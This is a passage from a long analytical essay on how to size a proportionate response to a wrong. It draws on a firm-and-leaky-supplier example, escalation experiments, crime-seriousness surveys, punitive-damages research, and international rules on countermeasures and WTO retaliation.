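No statute stops the firm's slide toward zero, but the firm can avoid it in two other ways. It can compare each lower sum with the original $10,000 instead of with the sum before it. Withholding $9,900 may seem to fit the leak just as well as withholding $10,000, but withholding $3,660 may clearly fit it less well. The firm can also set a lower limit based on its aim of deterring the supplier. If the supplier would ignore a loss of less than $5,000, withholding less than that wouldn't deter it. Both stopping points are imprecise, so two sensible firms might stop at different sums, but neither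 would have to reduce the sum to zero.

### When leniency is the mistake

Leniency can also be an error. Bronsther quotes Antony Duff, who thinks that punishing someone too leniently conveys less censure than the person deserves, and that this is dishonest and unjust. Yost defends the milder choice by arguing that every sentence in the judge's range is proportionate enough, so the judge does no injustice by failing to pick the best one.

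This defense depends on treating proportionality as a threshold. Someone who thinks a sentence should be as close as possible to the best one could object to Yost's own example. If we ignore the 10% chance that the best sentence isn't one of the three in the table, the judge's average error when she imposes two years and nine months is 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 3, or 1.2 months. If she takes a month off, it rises to 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.15 × 4, or 1.6 months. By this measure, the shorter sentence is the worse choice, even if the two feel equally fitting. Yost's principle therefore applies only if small departures from the best sentence don't matter, or if a month of unnecessary prison matters more than a month of insufficient punishment.

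Leniency can also encourage further wrongs. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this with computer tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The winning program, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied the other player's last move. Axelrod recalls in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that he had expected being slow to anger to be best, but the results persuaded him that a player who waits to respond risks teaching the other that defecting works.

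Axelrod mainly advises countries to respond soon, though in moderation, when a rival tests the limits of an arms control agreement, because waiting for violations to pile up may make a much larger response necessary. A firm that complains to the arbitrator after the first leak may therefore do less harm than one that puts up with three leaks and then tries to ruin the supplier. This supports a mild response over doing nothing, but it is not a reason to choose a harsh one.

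### Responses of different kinds

Yost mainly discusses prison terms of different lengths, and says his view also covers fines. Different amounts of the same punishment are easy to rank. But his principle applies only when one option is clearly less invasive, and punishments of different kinds may have no common measure of severity. The firm can't tell whether the warning or the withheld payment is harsher, so the principle doesn't require either.

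A firm that can't tell which of two responses to a supplier is milder can still make each of them milder. It could send the warning only to companies that share files with the supplier instead of publishing it, or withhold $8,000 instead of $10,000. These changes are improvements if the milder versions would work equally well. The firm still couldn't rank the two reduced options, but it could let the supplier choose between them, which would at least avoid imposing the one the supplier dreads more.

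### How people misjudge the harm they return

Unlike the arguments so far, a further argument from Yost applies when retaliators tend to make mistakes in one direction. When he doesn't know whether his young daughter needs to go to bed earlier or later than usual, he keeps to the planned time, because the error could go either way. But he cites a study which found that black men received federal sentences 13% longer than white men, after controlling for age, education and criminal history. A judge can't tell which black defendants would otherwise get too long a sentence, but she knows the likely direction of the error, so she should lower the sentence. The same reasoning would apply to retaliators if they tended to do more harm than they intended.

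*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) found a tendency of this kind in an experiment on physical force. In each of six pairs, both people rested their left index finger beneath a small lever. A motor first pressed one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds. Each was told to use the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force grew by an average of 38% per turn and rose by 3.2 newtons over eight turns, with a significant increase in every pair.

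The researchers then tested 12 more people individually to find out why. The motor pressed on each person's left finger, and they tried to reproduce the force. They consistently pressed too hard when they used their right finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and reduces them, so a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. The joystick bypasses this mechanism because the hand doesn't produce the force directly. So two children who each insist that the other hit harder may both be honestly reporting what they felt.

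The psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues found a similar pattern with money. Their paper *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (2008) reports five experiments based on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another. Medical Xpress' *The more you take the more you lose* (2008) describes one with 40 students. In one version, a player with $100 gave the other $50. When they swapped roles, the players who had received the money gave back $49.50 on average. In the other version, a player took $50 from the other's $100, which produced the same even split. After swapping roles, the players who had lost the $50 left their partners with only $42 on average.

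That would mean they took $58, 16% more than they had lost. But Medical Xpress also reports the amount as $48, which conflicts with that figure and would mean they didn't escalate in that exchange, so the 16% is uncertain. The students didn't keep the money, but the researchers found the same pattern when people in downtown Chicago played for $10 they could keep.

The two sides also saw the same act differently. In *How Conflicts Escalate*, Krakovsky reports that participants thought a player who gave them $50 was more generous than one who took only $30 of their $100, although the second left them with $20 more. The players who took money didn't realize how greedy they seemed. This difference could start a feud even between people who want to be fair, since each would think the other had overreacted.

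Other studies suggest that taking doesn't always escalate. In *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* (2023), people who had lost money could take some from a third person, and they took about as much as they had lost. But they weren't retaliating, since the third person had done nothing to them. Some escalation may come from repetition rather than revenge. In *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* (2017), players who could take up to 500 cents took an average of 302 in the first wave, 425 in the second and 496 in the third. *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity* adds that social norms, emotions and opinions of the other person affect how people repay what others do to them.

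Stopping to think can also make people escalate less. University of Chicago's *Why fight?* describes seven experiments from 2019 in which more than 1,000 people could give money to someone else or take it. Encouraging them to deliberate, even with very simple questions, reduced escalation. Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, was struck by how hard it was to get people to escalate at all. Waiting a day before choosing a response might therefore help the firm as much as a formula for making the response milder. This is consistent with Axelrod's advice to respond soon, since a day's delay is unlikely to convince the supplier that leaking files is worthwhile.

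### How large a discount would stop escalation

If retaliators tend to return too much, they could aim to return less than they received. Tit for Tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournaments, can get stuck in an endless feud because each act of retaliation provokes another. Axelrod suggested that it might be better to return only nine-tenths of what the other side did. If both sides did this and judged the harm accurately, the tenth reply would be only 35% as severe as the original act, and the feud would fade.

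In the force experiment, people who tried to return an equal force returned 1.38 times as much. If they had aimed for nine-tenths of the force they felt and made the same proportional error, they would have returned 0.9 × 1.38, or about 1.24 times as much, and the force would still have grown by 24% per turn. To stop it from growing, both people would have had to aim for at most 1/1.38, or about 72%, of the force they felt.

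If only one person reduces the force, that person has to make up for both people's errors. Two turns multiply the force by 1.38 × 1.38, or about 1.9, so the person would have to aim for slightly less than 53% of what they felt.

| Share each person aims to return | Growth over two turns if both do this | Growth over two turns if only one does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 1.90 | × 1.90 |
| 90% | × 1.54 | × 1.71 |
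| 72% | × 0.99 | × 1.37 |
| 50% | × 0.48 | × 0.95 |

These figures are at most an analogy for moral harm. The error in the force experiment came from the way the brain processes touch, and it shrank greatly when people used a joystick. A firm that withholds a payment or publishes a warning doesn't feel its own action, so in this respect it is more like a joystick user. Force is also measured on a ratio scale, so 72% of a force has a definite meaning. Nobody can aim for 72% of the badness of exposing 20 customers without first solving the measurement problems that made the comparison unclear. The sample was also small, and the participants were following instructions, not avenging a wrong.

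Keysar's experiments are closer to real retaliation because they involve social meaning instead of touch, but they would suggest a different size of reduction. If people who lose $50 take $58 in return, aiming to take less than about 86% of the loss would stop the escalation, assuming the same error on every turn. The evidence supports a milder response when the firm is unsure how harsh its response would be, but it doesn't show how much milder.

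### Repair and prevention

All these methods start from a list of ways to harm a wrongdoer and try to choose a mild one. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, a forum post, rejects that starting point. It endorses the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the only reason to consider how much a response might hurt someone is to avoid hurting them. Someone who has been wronged should look for ways to repair the damage and prevent similar damage. Making the wrongdoer pay for the repair also discourages wrongdoing, but the payment is limited to the cost of the repair.

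The firm's list of five responses looks poor from this point of view. None of them helps the 20 customers whose information the supplier leaked, and only withholding the payment is certain to recover any of the firm's money. The firm could instead ask the supplier to cover its $40,000 loss and to pay for services that protect the customers against fraud. It could also cut off the supplier's access to its files, which might prevent another leak better than any of the five responses would and would do the supplier little harm.

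Repair isn't always the mildest option for the wrongdoer, since paying $40,000 would cost the supplier four times as much as losing the $10,000 payment. But the firm can calculate its financial loss without deciding how bad it is for the supplier to pay, so repair avoids the difficult comparison that retaliation requires. The money also helps the firm, whereas leaking the supplier's files would only create new victims.

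Compensation can exceed the loss without being a punishment. The post suggests asking how much the injured person would have demanded beforehand to agree to the act. If someone gains $100,000 by costing another person $20,000, a fair deal might repay the $20,000 and split the remaining $80,000 equally, giving the injured person $60,000. There is also a psychological reason to pay more than the loss. Keysar told Krakovsky that undoing a negative act takes more than repaying it in kind, so the firm might feel it was still owed something if a supplier returned exactly $40,000.

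Under the post's rule, people may impose losses on these terms only if the losses are reversible, and nobody can undo the exposure of the firm's customers. According to the post, some harms are beyond repair, as when a rocket lands on an irreplaceable work of art instead of a car, but the person responsible should still pay compensation and repair what they can.

A commenter on the post points out a harder problem: most thieves get away with it. As Nozick's arithmetic showed, a thief who usually escapes can still profit even if he repays everything he is caught stealing. He may also be unable to pay for the thefts nobody traced to him, so a court may have to deter him with some other punishment. Another commenter replies that people trying to prevent harm can still choose a response that hurts the wrongdoer, as long as they choose it because it prevents harm and not because it hurts. On that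 view, the firm should first look for ways to repair the damage and prevent another leak without harming anyone. It would need to compare harmful responses only if those measures were not enough.

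## Whether people agree on how bad harms are

Several of the arguments so far depend on people's judgments. Hurka's rough ratios between duties rest on intuition, and the living-standard method works only if different assessors would put the same harm in the same band. Since the 1960s, criminologists and psychologists have asked tens of thousands of people how serious various crimes are. Their results help show whether people put harmful acts in the same order, and whether the numbers people give contain any information beyond that order.

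### Rating crimes as multiples of one another

Much of this research uses magnitude estimation, in which people rate each item as a multiple of a reference item. If stealing a bicycle counts as 10, someone who thinks another crime is twice as serious gives it 20. S. S. Stevens, who also devised the classification of scales, used the method in the 1950s to study sensations such as loudness.

The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang applied it to crime in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964). *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (1985), a US Bureau of Justice Statistics report that Wolfgang helped write, describes their work. They had judges, police officers and students rate 141 one-sentence descriptions of offenses from Philadelphia's police code. University of Pennsylvania students then rated a shorter list of 21 offenses, both on an 11-point scale and with any numbers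 they liked.

Sellin and Wolfgang thought the unrestricted ratings formed a ratio scale. The raters were judging ratios directly, and a score of zero would mean that an act was not serious at all. They also had a way to check the ratings. In Stevens's experiments, the perceived strength of a sensation rose as a power of its physical strength. Most crimes have no physical strength to measure, but thefts have a dollar value, so researchers could test whether

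S = k × M^b

where S is the rated seriousness of a theft, M is the amount stolen, and k and b are constants. Ratings of theft fit this formula closely. In a later national survey, stealing property from outside a building scored 1.7 if the property was worth $10, 3.6 for $100, 6.9 for $1,000 and 10.9 for $10,000. Each tenfold increase in value multiplied the score by about two, which makes b roughly 0.27.

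If we take those ratings at face value, halving the amount stolen makes a theft only about 17% less serious. A theft half as serious as one of $40,000 would be about $3,000. A firm that wanted its response to be half as bad as its supplier's leak would therefore make it much too severe if it caused half the dollar loss.

But the fit is weaker evidence for a ratio scale than it looks. If S is a power of M, so is S squared, so thefts would fit the formula just as well if every score were squared. Squaring would turn a crime rated ten times as serious as another into one rated a hundred times as serious, so the test can't show which set of ratios is correct. The Bureau of Justice Statistics also acknowledges that applying the formula to crimes without a dollar value is an assumption, although it thinks other experiments support that assumption.

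### The 1977 survey

The largest study of this kind, the National Survey of Crime Severity, surveyed about 60,000 American adults over six months, beginning in July 1977. Interviewers told them that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a seriousness of 10 and asked them to rate other events by comparison. Each person rated only 25 of the survey's 204 events.

The researchers combined the answers using geometric means, which keep a few very large numbers from dominating the result. They then expressed each score as a multiple of the seriousness of stealing one dollar, so the published scores can't be compared with the bicycle's 10.

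| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| A bomb in a public building kills 20 people | 72.1 |
| A bomb in a public building kills one person | 43.9 |
| A man stabs his wife to death | 39.2 |
| A factory knowingly pollutes a city's water and 20 people die | 39.1 |
| A woman stabs her husband to death | 27.9 |
| A bomb in a public building injures nobody | 24.5 |
| A legislator takes a $10,000 bribe from a company | 16.9 |
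| A burglar steals $1,000 from a home | 9.6 |
| Someone beats a victim, who needs no medical treatment | 7.3 |
| A burglar steals $100 from a home | 3.1 |
| A child under 16 skips school | 0.2 |

People generally rated violent crimes as more serious than property crimes, but the amount stolen could reverse the order. They rated a $1,000 burglary as more serious than a beating that needed no treatment, and a $100 burglary as less serious. The living-standard method gives a different result, because von Hirsch and Jareborg count a burglar's intrusion on privacy as a serious harm even when he takes little.

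Some of the scores are out of order. A bomb that slightly injured one person scored 33.0, while one that slightly injured 20 people scored 30.5. A beating that put the victim in the hospital scored 6.9, less than the beating that needed no treatment. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests this may have happened because no one saw all 204 events, so different people may have rated the two versions of an act. A difference of two or three points isn't enough to show that people consider one act worse than another.

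### How far people share an order

Researchers who repeated Sellin and Wolfgang's study elsewhere found similar rankings. They mostly reported correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores lie on a straight rising line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. In Canada, 2,745 students, judges and office managers rated 14 offenses, and the correlations between groups were all above 0.88. In Taiwan, Marlene Hsu studied 547 people, including students, police officers and judges, and the men's average ratings correlated at 0.95 with the original ratings from Philadelphia. In Puerto Rico, Angel Velez-Diaz and Edwin Megargee compared 83 young prisoners with 92 students at a vocational school. The two groups differed significantly on only 10 of 141 offenses, and chance alone would produce about seven such differences.

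People do not always agree on how serious crimes are. Los, Ignatans and Pease, in *First Generation Immigrant Judgements of Offence Seriousness*, studied how crime victims in England and Wales rated the offenses they had suffered. First-generation immigrants rated offenses against the person much as everyone else did, but those of Asian origin rated vehicle and property crime differently. Gottfredson (1981), in *Describing Probation Populations*, found signs that offenders saw crimes very differently from police officers, lawyers and judges, which conflicts with the Puerto Rican result.

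Averages also hide disagreement between individuals. In a 1974 study by the sociologist Peter Rossi and his colleagues, 200 adults in Baltimore sorted crimes into nine levels of seriousness. The average ratings of Black and white participants had a correlation of 0.89, and those of men and women 0.94. But the typical correlation between one person's ratings and the average for the whole sample was only 0.54. One person's correlation was −0.78, which means they ranked the crimes almost backwards or misunderstood the task.

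The people in a particular dispute may not share the average view of how bad a harm is. For example, the public might reliably rank one response as worse than another while the firm and its supplier disagree about which is worse.

These studies mainly support the view that people can rank wrongs, at least when the wrongs differ greatly. They can't show that every pair of wrongs can be ranked, because participants had to give every act a number. Someone who thought a bribe and a beating were incomparable would still have had to score both, and the researchers would have recorded a ranking.

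### Whether the numbers contain more than an order

Two groups can rank crimes in the same order and still disagree about how much more serious one crime is than another. In 1980, Tarald Kvålseth asked 25 Norwegian students to rate crimes and compared the results with earlier ratings from Canada and from Harvard. The correlations were at least 0.90, but the Norwegians spread their scores much more widely. When they rated one crime as ten times as serious as another, the other groups' scores for those crimes differed by a factor of only about four.

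Robert Figlio found the same pattern within the United States. He compared 216 university students with 717 inmates of adult and juvenile institutions. When the groups could choose their own numbers, they agreed on the order of the crimes, less on the distances between them, and little on how much harm each one did. On an 11-point scale, both the order and the spacing were similar. A scale with fixed ends may overstate their agreement, because nobody can rate a crime above 11, however much worse than the others they think it is.

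A scale can also be too coarse to show differences that people recognize. Anderson's *A Comparison of Offense Seriousness Scales* describes a six-level scale that researchers in Racine, Wisconsin, based on legal categories. Its top level includes both robbery and homicide. In the 1977 survey, stabbing someone to death scored 35.7, while using force to rob someone of $10 without hurting them scored 5.1.

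The survey's scores give strange results when an agent uses them to choose between risks. Killing 20 people with a bomb scored 72.1, only 1.6 times the 43.9 for killing one. Suppose an agent has to choose between an act that is certain to kill one person and an act that has a 60% chance of killing 20 and does no wrong if nobody dies. The expected scores are 43.9 and 43.3 (0.6 × 72.1), so the agent would choose the second act, although it would kill 12 people on average. The ratio is low partly because bombing a building is serious even if it hurts nobody. But subtracting the 24.5 points for a harmless bombing from both scores still leaves 20 deaths only about two and a half times as bad as one. Few people would accept that ratio when deciding whom to put at risk, so the survey can't replace the method of inferring seriousness from the risks a conscientious person would take.

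Researchers have also disagreed about whether scores can be added. Ken Pease and his colleagues asked 286 people how serious it would be to commit the same offense twice. Only 32% thought it would be exactly twice as serious, and 48% thought it would be less than twice as serious. In a second study, 75% of 222 people gave answers of less than twice. Charles Wellford and Michael Wiatrowski seemed to find the opposite. They asked 118 students in Florida to rate complicated crimes as a whole, then added up the scores for the separate parts of each crime. The sums and the overall ratings had a correlation of 0.97.

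These findings conflict less than they seem to. A correlation shows that the crimes with the highest totals were also the ones people rated most serious, but it could be just as high if every total were 30% too large. Gottfredson calls the assumption that scores can be added "untenable." He and his colleagues found that a larger loss makes a theft much more serious but matters less in a robbery, and makes no difference when the victim dies. So the firm couldn't add two scores to find out how bad it would be to both withhold the payment and publish the warning.

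Gottfredson also found about six dimensions behind people's judgments of seriousness: vice, bodily harm, property loss, public disorder, fraud and major drug crime. Two crimes could therefore get the same score for different reasons. A single score doesn't show how someone traded one dimension off against another, which is similar to Husak's problem of combining deprivation with stigma.

Parton, Hansel and Stratton (1990) make the most direct criticism of the 1977 survey in *Measuring Crime Seriousness*. They argue that some of its results could mean that as many as a quarter of the participants weren't estimating magnitudes. A person might, for example, have written 11, 12 and 13 for three increasingly serious crimes without meaning that the third was only 18% worse than the first. Such answers preserve the order of the crimes but distort the ratios between them. If three quarters of people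 thought murder was 100 times as serious as a certain theft, and the rest gave murder a number only twice as high, the geometric mean of the ratios would be about 38.

Parton and colleagues also think that most of the differences the survey found between social groups are impossible to interpret because of its version of the method. For example, Black participants gave lower scores on average than white participants, and victims gave higher scores than non-victims. These groups might have seen crime differently, or they might only have used numbers differently. Parton and colleagues also object that some descriptions mentioned the status of the people involved and others didn't. Participants rated a man who killed his wife as much worse than a woman who killed her husband, and there is no good way to tell from the survey how much of such a gap comes from the status information.

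Supporters of magnitude estimation tried to test it in the laboratory by asking people to express seriousness in other ways, such as squeezing a handgrip or drawing a line. If someone squeezes twice as hard for a crime they rate twice as high, this suggests they use numbers consistently. Parton and colleagues reply that such experiments are irrelevant to whether the survey itself worked. Students who have practiced in a laboratory may handle ratios well even if people answering an interviewer at home did not.

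Magnitude estimation is also demanding. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), a general study of how crowds rate things, compared it with star ratings and with choosing the better of two items. Magnitude estimation took the longest per question, and many participants found it hard to adjust their scale because they had to remember all their earlier ratings. They preferred the rankings that came from comparing pairs. Comparing every pair of the 204 events in the 1977 survey would take 20,706 questions, but the firm has only five responses to compare, so it would need ten.

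Researchers are still working on how to measure seriousness. *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025), a review in the *Journal of Criminology* that also develops a new scale, notes that earlier studies focused on how harmful and how wrongful crimes are. Those studies often failed to combine these systematically with the offender's intent or to consider each offense's wider category. For someone choosing a retaliation, separate ratings of harm, wrongness and intent would be more useful than one overall score, since an act can rate high on one and low on another. Other criminologists, including Sherman, have sought a more practical measure than public ratings, such as an index that weights crimes by their sentences.

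### Outrage, punishment and dollars

Civil juries in the United States face a similar task when they set punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter a defendant rather than to compensate the victim. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, investigated why these awards vary so much. They paid 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, $35 each to read descriptions of ten cases in which a product had injured a customer. They varied the size of the company and sometimes the severity of the injury, making 28 versions in all. In every version the company had already been ordered to pay $200,000 in compensation.

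Each participant answered only one kind of question. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, from 0 to 6. Another rated how severely it should be punished, also from 0 to 6. A third chose an amount of punitive damages in dollars, with no upper limit.

The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each case and taking the median as the verdict. They repeated this many times and measured how closely the sets of verdicts matched one another.

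| What the juries judged | Correlation with 12 members | Correlation with 30 members |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage (0 to 6) | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment (0 to 6) | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Damages in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Groups that differed in sex, ethnicity, income, age and education ranked the punishments in nearly the same order, with a median correlation of 0.99. But the dollar awards were erratic. In the case that people most wanted to punish, the median award was $2 million, and 95% of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

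Sunstein and his colleagues attribute the difference to jurors estimating magnitudes without a reference point. Suppose one juror gives a case 200 and another gives it 10. If the next case seems two and a half times as bad to both, the first juror gives it 500 and the second gives it 25. They agree about the ratio, but their numbers are 20 times apart because they started with different numbers. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), the technical version of the study, concludes that juries find some kinds of judgment far easier than others.

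This explanation makes the experiment less damaging to Hurka's view than it appears from the dollar figures. The jurors may have judged fairly well how bad the cases were relative to one another and lacked only a way to convert those judgments into dollars. Courts face the same anchoring problem when they set prison terms. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Saks and others in which telling people about typical awards for similar injuries greatly reduced the variation. The firm could likewise look up what other companies have done about similar leaks, though this wouldn't show whether the usual response is right.

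The 0.89 correlation on punishment is also less useful than it sounds. The average ratings of the cases ran from 0.46 to 5.14, and people can easily agree that a case near the bottom is less serious than one near the top. But 12 of the 28 versions had averages between 4.70 and 5.14. Juries could disagree about the order of those 12 and still reach a high overall correlation, and a retaliator most needs help with close cases.

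The study also shows that outrage and harm affect people's judgments separately. When the injury was worse but the company's behavior was the same, people were no more outraged, but they wanted slightly more punishment, and the average award rose from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. Asking people how outrageous a response is may therefore reveal little about how much harm it does.

The simulated jurors never spoke to one another. Sunstein and his colleagues used the median because earlier research had found that it predicted group decisions well, but they noted that discussion can push a group toward extremes. Their later paper *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000) tested this with more than 3,000 people in more than 500 mock juries. Discussion raised dollar awards above what the median juror had wanted beforehand and made them even less predictable. On a rating scale, it made severe judgments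 more severe and lenient ones more lenient. This supports the view that unclear comparisons call for a milder response, at least when a group is choosing an amount of money. If the firm's directors behave like these juries, they will tend to settle on a higher figure than most of them first thought was right, which gives them a reason to lower it.

Exxon paid for the 1997 study while fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, so it stood to gain from evidence that such awards are arbitrary. The researchers thanked Exxon for its support and said it bore no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. The funding makes evidence that other people gathered from real trials more important, though it doesn't show that the study's results are wrong.

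That evidence is mixed. Theodore Eisenberg and his colleagues found that the compensation a jury awards explains almost half of the variation in punitive damages. In the 1997 experiment, compensation was $200,000 in every case, so participants couldn't use this cue, and the experiment may exaggerate how erratic real juries are. In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues reply that more than half of the variation remains unexplained, and that Eisenberg's figures are for the logarithms of the awards. Defendants pay in dollars, and logarithms make large differences in dollars look small. In base 10, the logarithms of $10,000 and $1 million are 4 and 6.

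They add that awards can be predictable without making sense. Victims of commercial fraud usually receive more compensation than people with physical injuries. If juries base punitive damages on compensation, they will punish fraud more heavily even when they think it is less outrageous. People who saw both kinds of case side by side would probably reject that result. Mark Kelman, another critic, questions how much consistency across different kinds of case matters, and suggests that people sometimes judge better without comparing them. A retaliator who compares the response directly with the original wrong can at least see the inconsistency.

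### Whether agreement shows who is right

In their 2007 article *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban reported even stronger agreement. They asked people to rank 24 short descriptions of conduct, mostly involving theft, violence and fraud, by how much punishment the person deserved. The rankings scored 0.95 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Participants agreed less about other conduct, such as drug offenses and prostitution. Robinson and Kurzban have argued that people share intuitions about wrongs like theft, violence and fraud partly because of how humans evolved.

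Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman replied in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* that this overstates the agreement. They cite research in which people disagree deeply about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. They argue that shared judgments come from an act's social meaning, which depends on culture and can change. A short description can also settle points that people would otherwise argue about. Almost everyone will condemn a man who "beats a stranger for no reason," but in a real case they may disagree about whether he had a reason.

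Both sides could be right about different cases. People may rank clearly described wrongs similarly and still disagree about which description fits what happened. The firm says its supplier leaked confidential files, but if the supplier says it was warning the public about a danger, a shared ranking of leaks and warnings won't settle their dispute. Robinson and Kurzban's result therefore supports the view that wrongs can be ranked, but mostly for wrongs whose facts and meaning nobody disputes.

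Even complete agreement would not prove that a ranking is correct. In the force-matching experiments, every pair of people escalated, and only the measuring equipment revealed their shared mistake. No equipment can check a judgment of seriousness. Respondents to the 1977 survey rated two people "willingly" engaging in a homosexual act as more serious (1.3) than being drunk in public (0.8). They also rated refusing to hire someone because of race as slightly less serious than stealing $1,000 worth of property from outside a building. Many people today would call both ratings wrong.

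Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no correct answer either. Kvålseth's students and the Canadians may have spaced crimes differently because one group was mistaken, because they used numbers differently, or because there is no correct spacing. Survey results alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Agreement matters more when the answer depends partly on convention. If von Hirsch is right that the amount of punishment needed to express a given amount of blame depends on custom, then how harsh a response is depends partly on how harsh people think it is. A public warning shames a supplier only if other companies treat it as shameful. But whether the 50 customers are harmed when the firm leaks their information doesn't depend on what most people think, so a firm that relied on a survey could repeat a common mistake.

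## How legal systems set the size of permitted retaliation

When people can't determine by moral judgment how much retaliation matches a wrong, a legal system can fix an amount and require everyone to use it. The laws of Hammurabi, issued in Babylonia around 1750 BCE, did this for physical injuries. According to Bedford's *Retaliation*, a high-status man who blinded another high-status man lost his own eye. He paid a fixed sum if he blinded a commoner and a smaller sum if he blinded a slave, apparently to the slave's owner.

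Bedford suggests that laws of this kind may originally have stopped injured families from taking excessive revenge and starting a spiral of attacks. A fixed penalty can prevent this even if it is arbitrary, as long as both sides accept it. But Hammurabi's penalties were a poor measure of harm, because all three victims lost an eye and the penalties differed only by the victims' rank.

### Countermeasures between states

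States have no common legislature to fix a list of penalties. When one state breaks an obligation to another, the injured state may take a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the first state comply. For example, it might close an air route it had promised by treaty to keep open.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted the main statement of the rules in 2001 as a set of articles on state responsibility. Article 51 requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered," taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. The commentary in the United Nations document *Article 51. Proportionality* distinguishes the "quantitative" size of the injury from "qualitative" factors, such as the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects, but offers no method for combining them.

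Earlier versions of the rule were more permissive. The award in the *Naulilaa* case condemned only reprisals "out of all proportion" to the original act, and a 1996 draft of the article prohibited countermeasures that were out of proportion. The commission chose a positive requirement that countermeasures be proportionate, because a negative one might allow too much latitude. The difference matters most when nobody can tell whether a response is worse than the wrong. The negative rule permits such a response because nobody can show that it is excessive, while the positive rule, if a tribunal reads it strictly, forbids it because nobody can show that it is proportionate.

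A countermeasure also has to serve the aim of getting the other state to comply. Article 51 sets an upper limit too, so even the mildest measure that would work can be disproportionate. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal combined the two ideas in ruling on a tax that Mexico had defended as a way to make the United States honor the North American Free Trade Agreement. It held that the tax was disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued the same aim without impairing the protection it owed to foreign investors.

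Sometimes the kind of right at stake matters more than the amount of damage. Hungary refused to finish a system of dams on the Danube that it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken the treaty without justification. But it found the diversion disproportionate, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its right to a fair share of the water.

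### The Air Services arbitration

The best-known attempt to compare a wrong with a countermeasure arose from a 1978 dispute over whether an airline could change planes partway through a route. Pan American World Airways planned six flights a week from the US West Coast to Paris, with passengers moving from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727 in London. France refused permission, arguing that its 1946 air agreement with the United States didn't allow airlines to switch to an aircraft of a different size in a third country. When Pan Am flew anyway, French police surrounded one of its planes at Orly airport, and the captain had to return to London without letting anyone off.

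In response, the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered a stop to Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles for as long as France kept out Pan Am's service. The order never took effect, according to the award in United Nations' *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), although the commission's commentary describes the flights as suspended. The two governments agreed to arbitration the day before the order was due to start.

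France asked the tribunal whether the United States had been entitled to respond in this way. The tribunal thought it had to consider the principle at stake, whether airlines could change aircraft in third countries, as well as how Pan Am's losses compared with those the order would have caused the French airlines. That principle mattered to the United States well beyond one route, because its air transport policy rested on agreements with many other countries. With this in mind, the tribunal found that the US measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate," but it admitted that neither side had supplied enough evidence to prove or disprove this and that it had to settle for a "very approximative appreciation."

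The principle may have decided the case. Measured in weekly flights, the US response was half as large as the original act, but the commission wrote in its commentary that the response's economic effect was rather more severe. If the tribunal had compared only economic effects, it would have had more reason to find the response excessive.

Taking principles into account also makes the result harder to check, because nobody knows how many lost flights a principle is worth. Most states in a dispute can claim that a principle is at stake, as France could by appealing to its control over its own airspace. Paul Reuter, one of the three arbitrators, agreed that principles count but wanted to judge them by their probable effects. A tribunal could then ask, for example, how many other routes the French position would have closed to US airlines. Reuter voted with his colleagues on this question, but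 he thought there could be "serious doubts" about whether the response was proportionate.

The tribunal also found it hard to judge the response because the United States might have wanted simple reciprocity, a faster settlement or a warning to other countries. A response large enough to warn other countries may be too large for reciprocity.

Because countermeasures can provoke further retaliation, the tribunal said that states should use them with great moderation and make a genuine effort to settle the dispute. It added that an injured state loses the right to start countermeasures once a court can protect it while the case is pending. By this standard, a firm that could get an interim order from an arbitrator would have little excuse for withholding payment from its supplier.

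### How the WTO calculates equivalent retaliation

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a narrower comparison. Its rules, as quoted in a legal filing by the US government's trade office (USTR), require retaliation to be "equivalent" to the "nullification or impairment" that a breach causes. In practice, the retaliation usually has to match the value of the trade that the injured country loses.

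A country can retaliate only after a long procedure. A panel first decides whether the other country has broken the rules. If it has, it gets a reasonable period to comply. If it doesn't comply, the injured country can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the other country's goods. If the two countries disagree on the amount, an arbitrator, usually the original panel, sets it. The arbitrator can't award more than the injured country requested.

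A dispute over washing machines shows how much the size of permitted retaliation depends on assumptions. The United States had imposed anti-dumping duties on washers from Korea. These are extra tariffs on goods that companies sell abroad for less than at home. US officials calculated the average price difference using zeroing, which counts any sale above the home price as a difference of zero. If a company sells one washer abroad for $50 less than at home and another for $50 more, the average difference is zero without zeroing and $25 with it.

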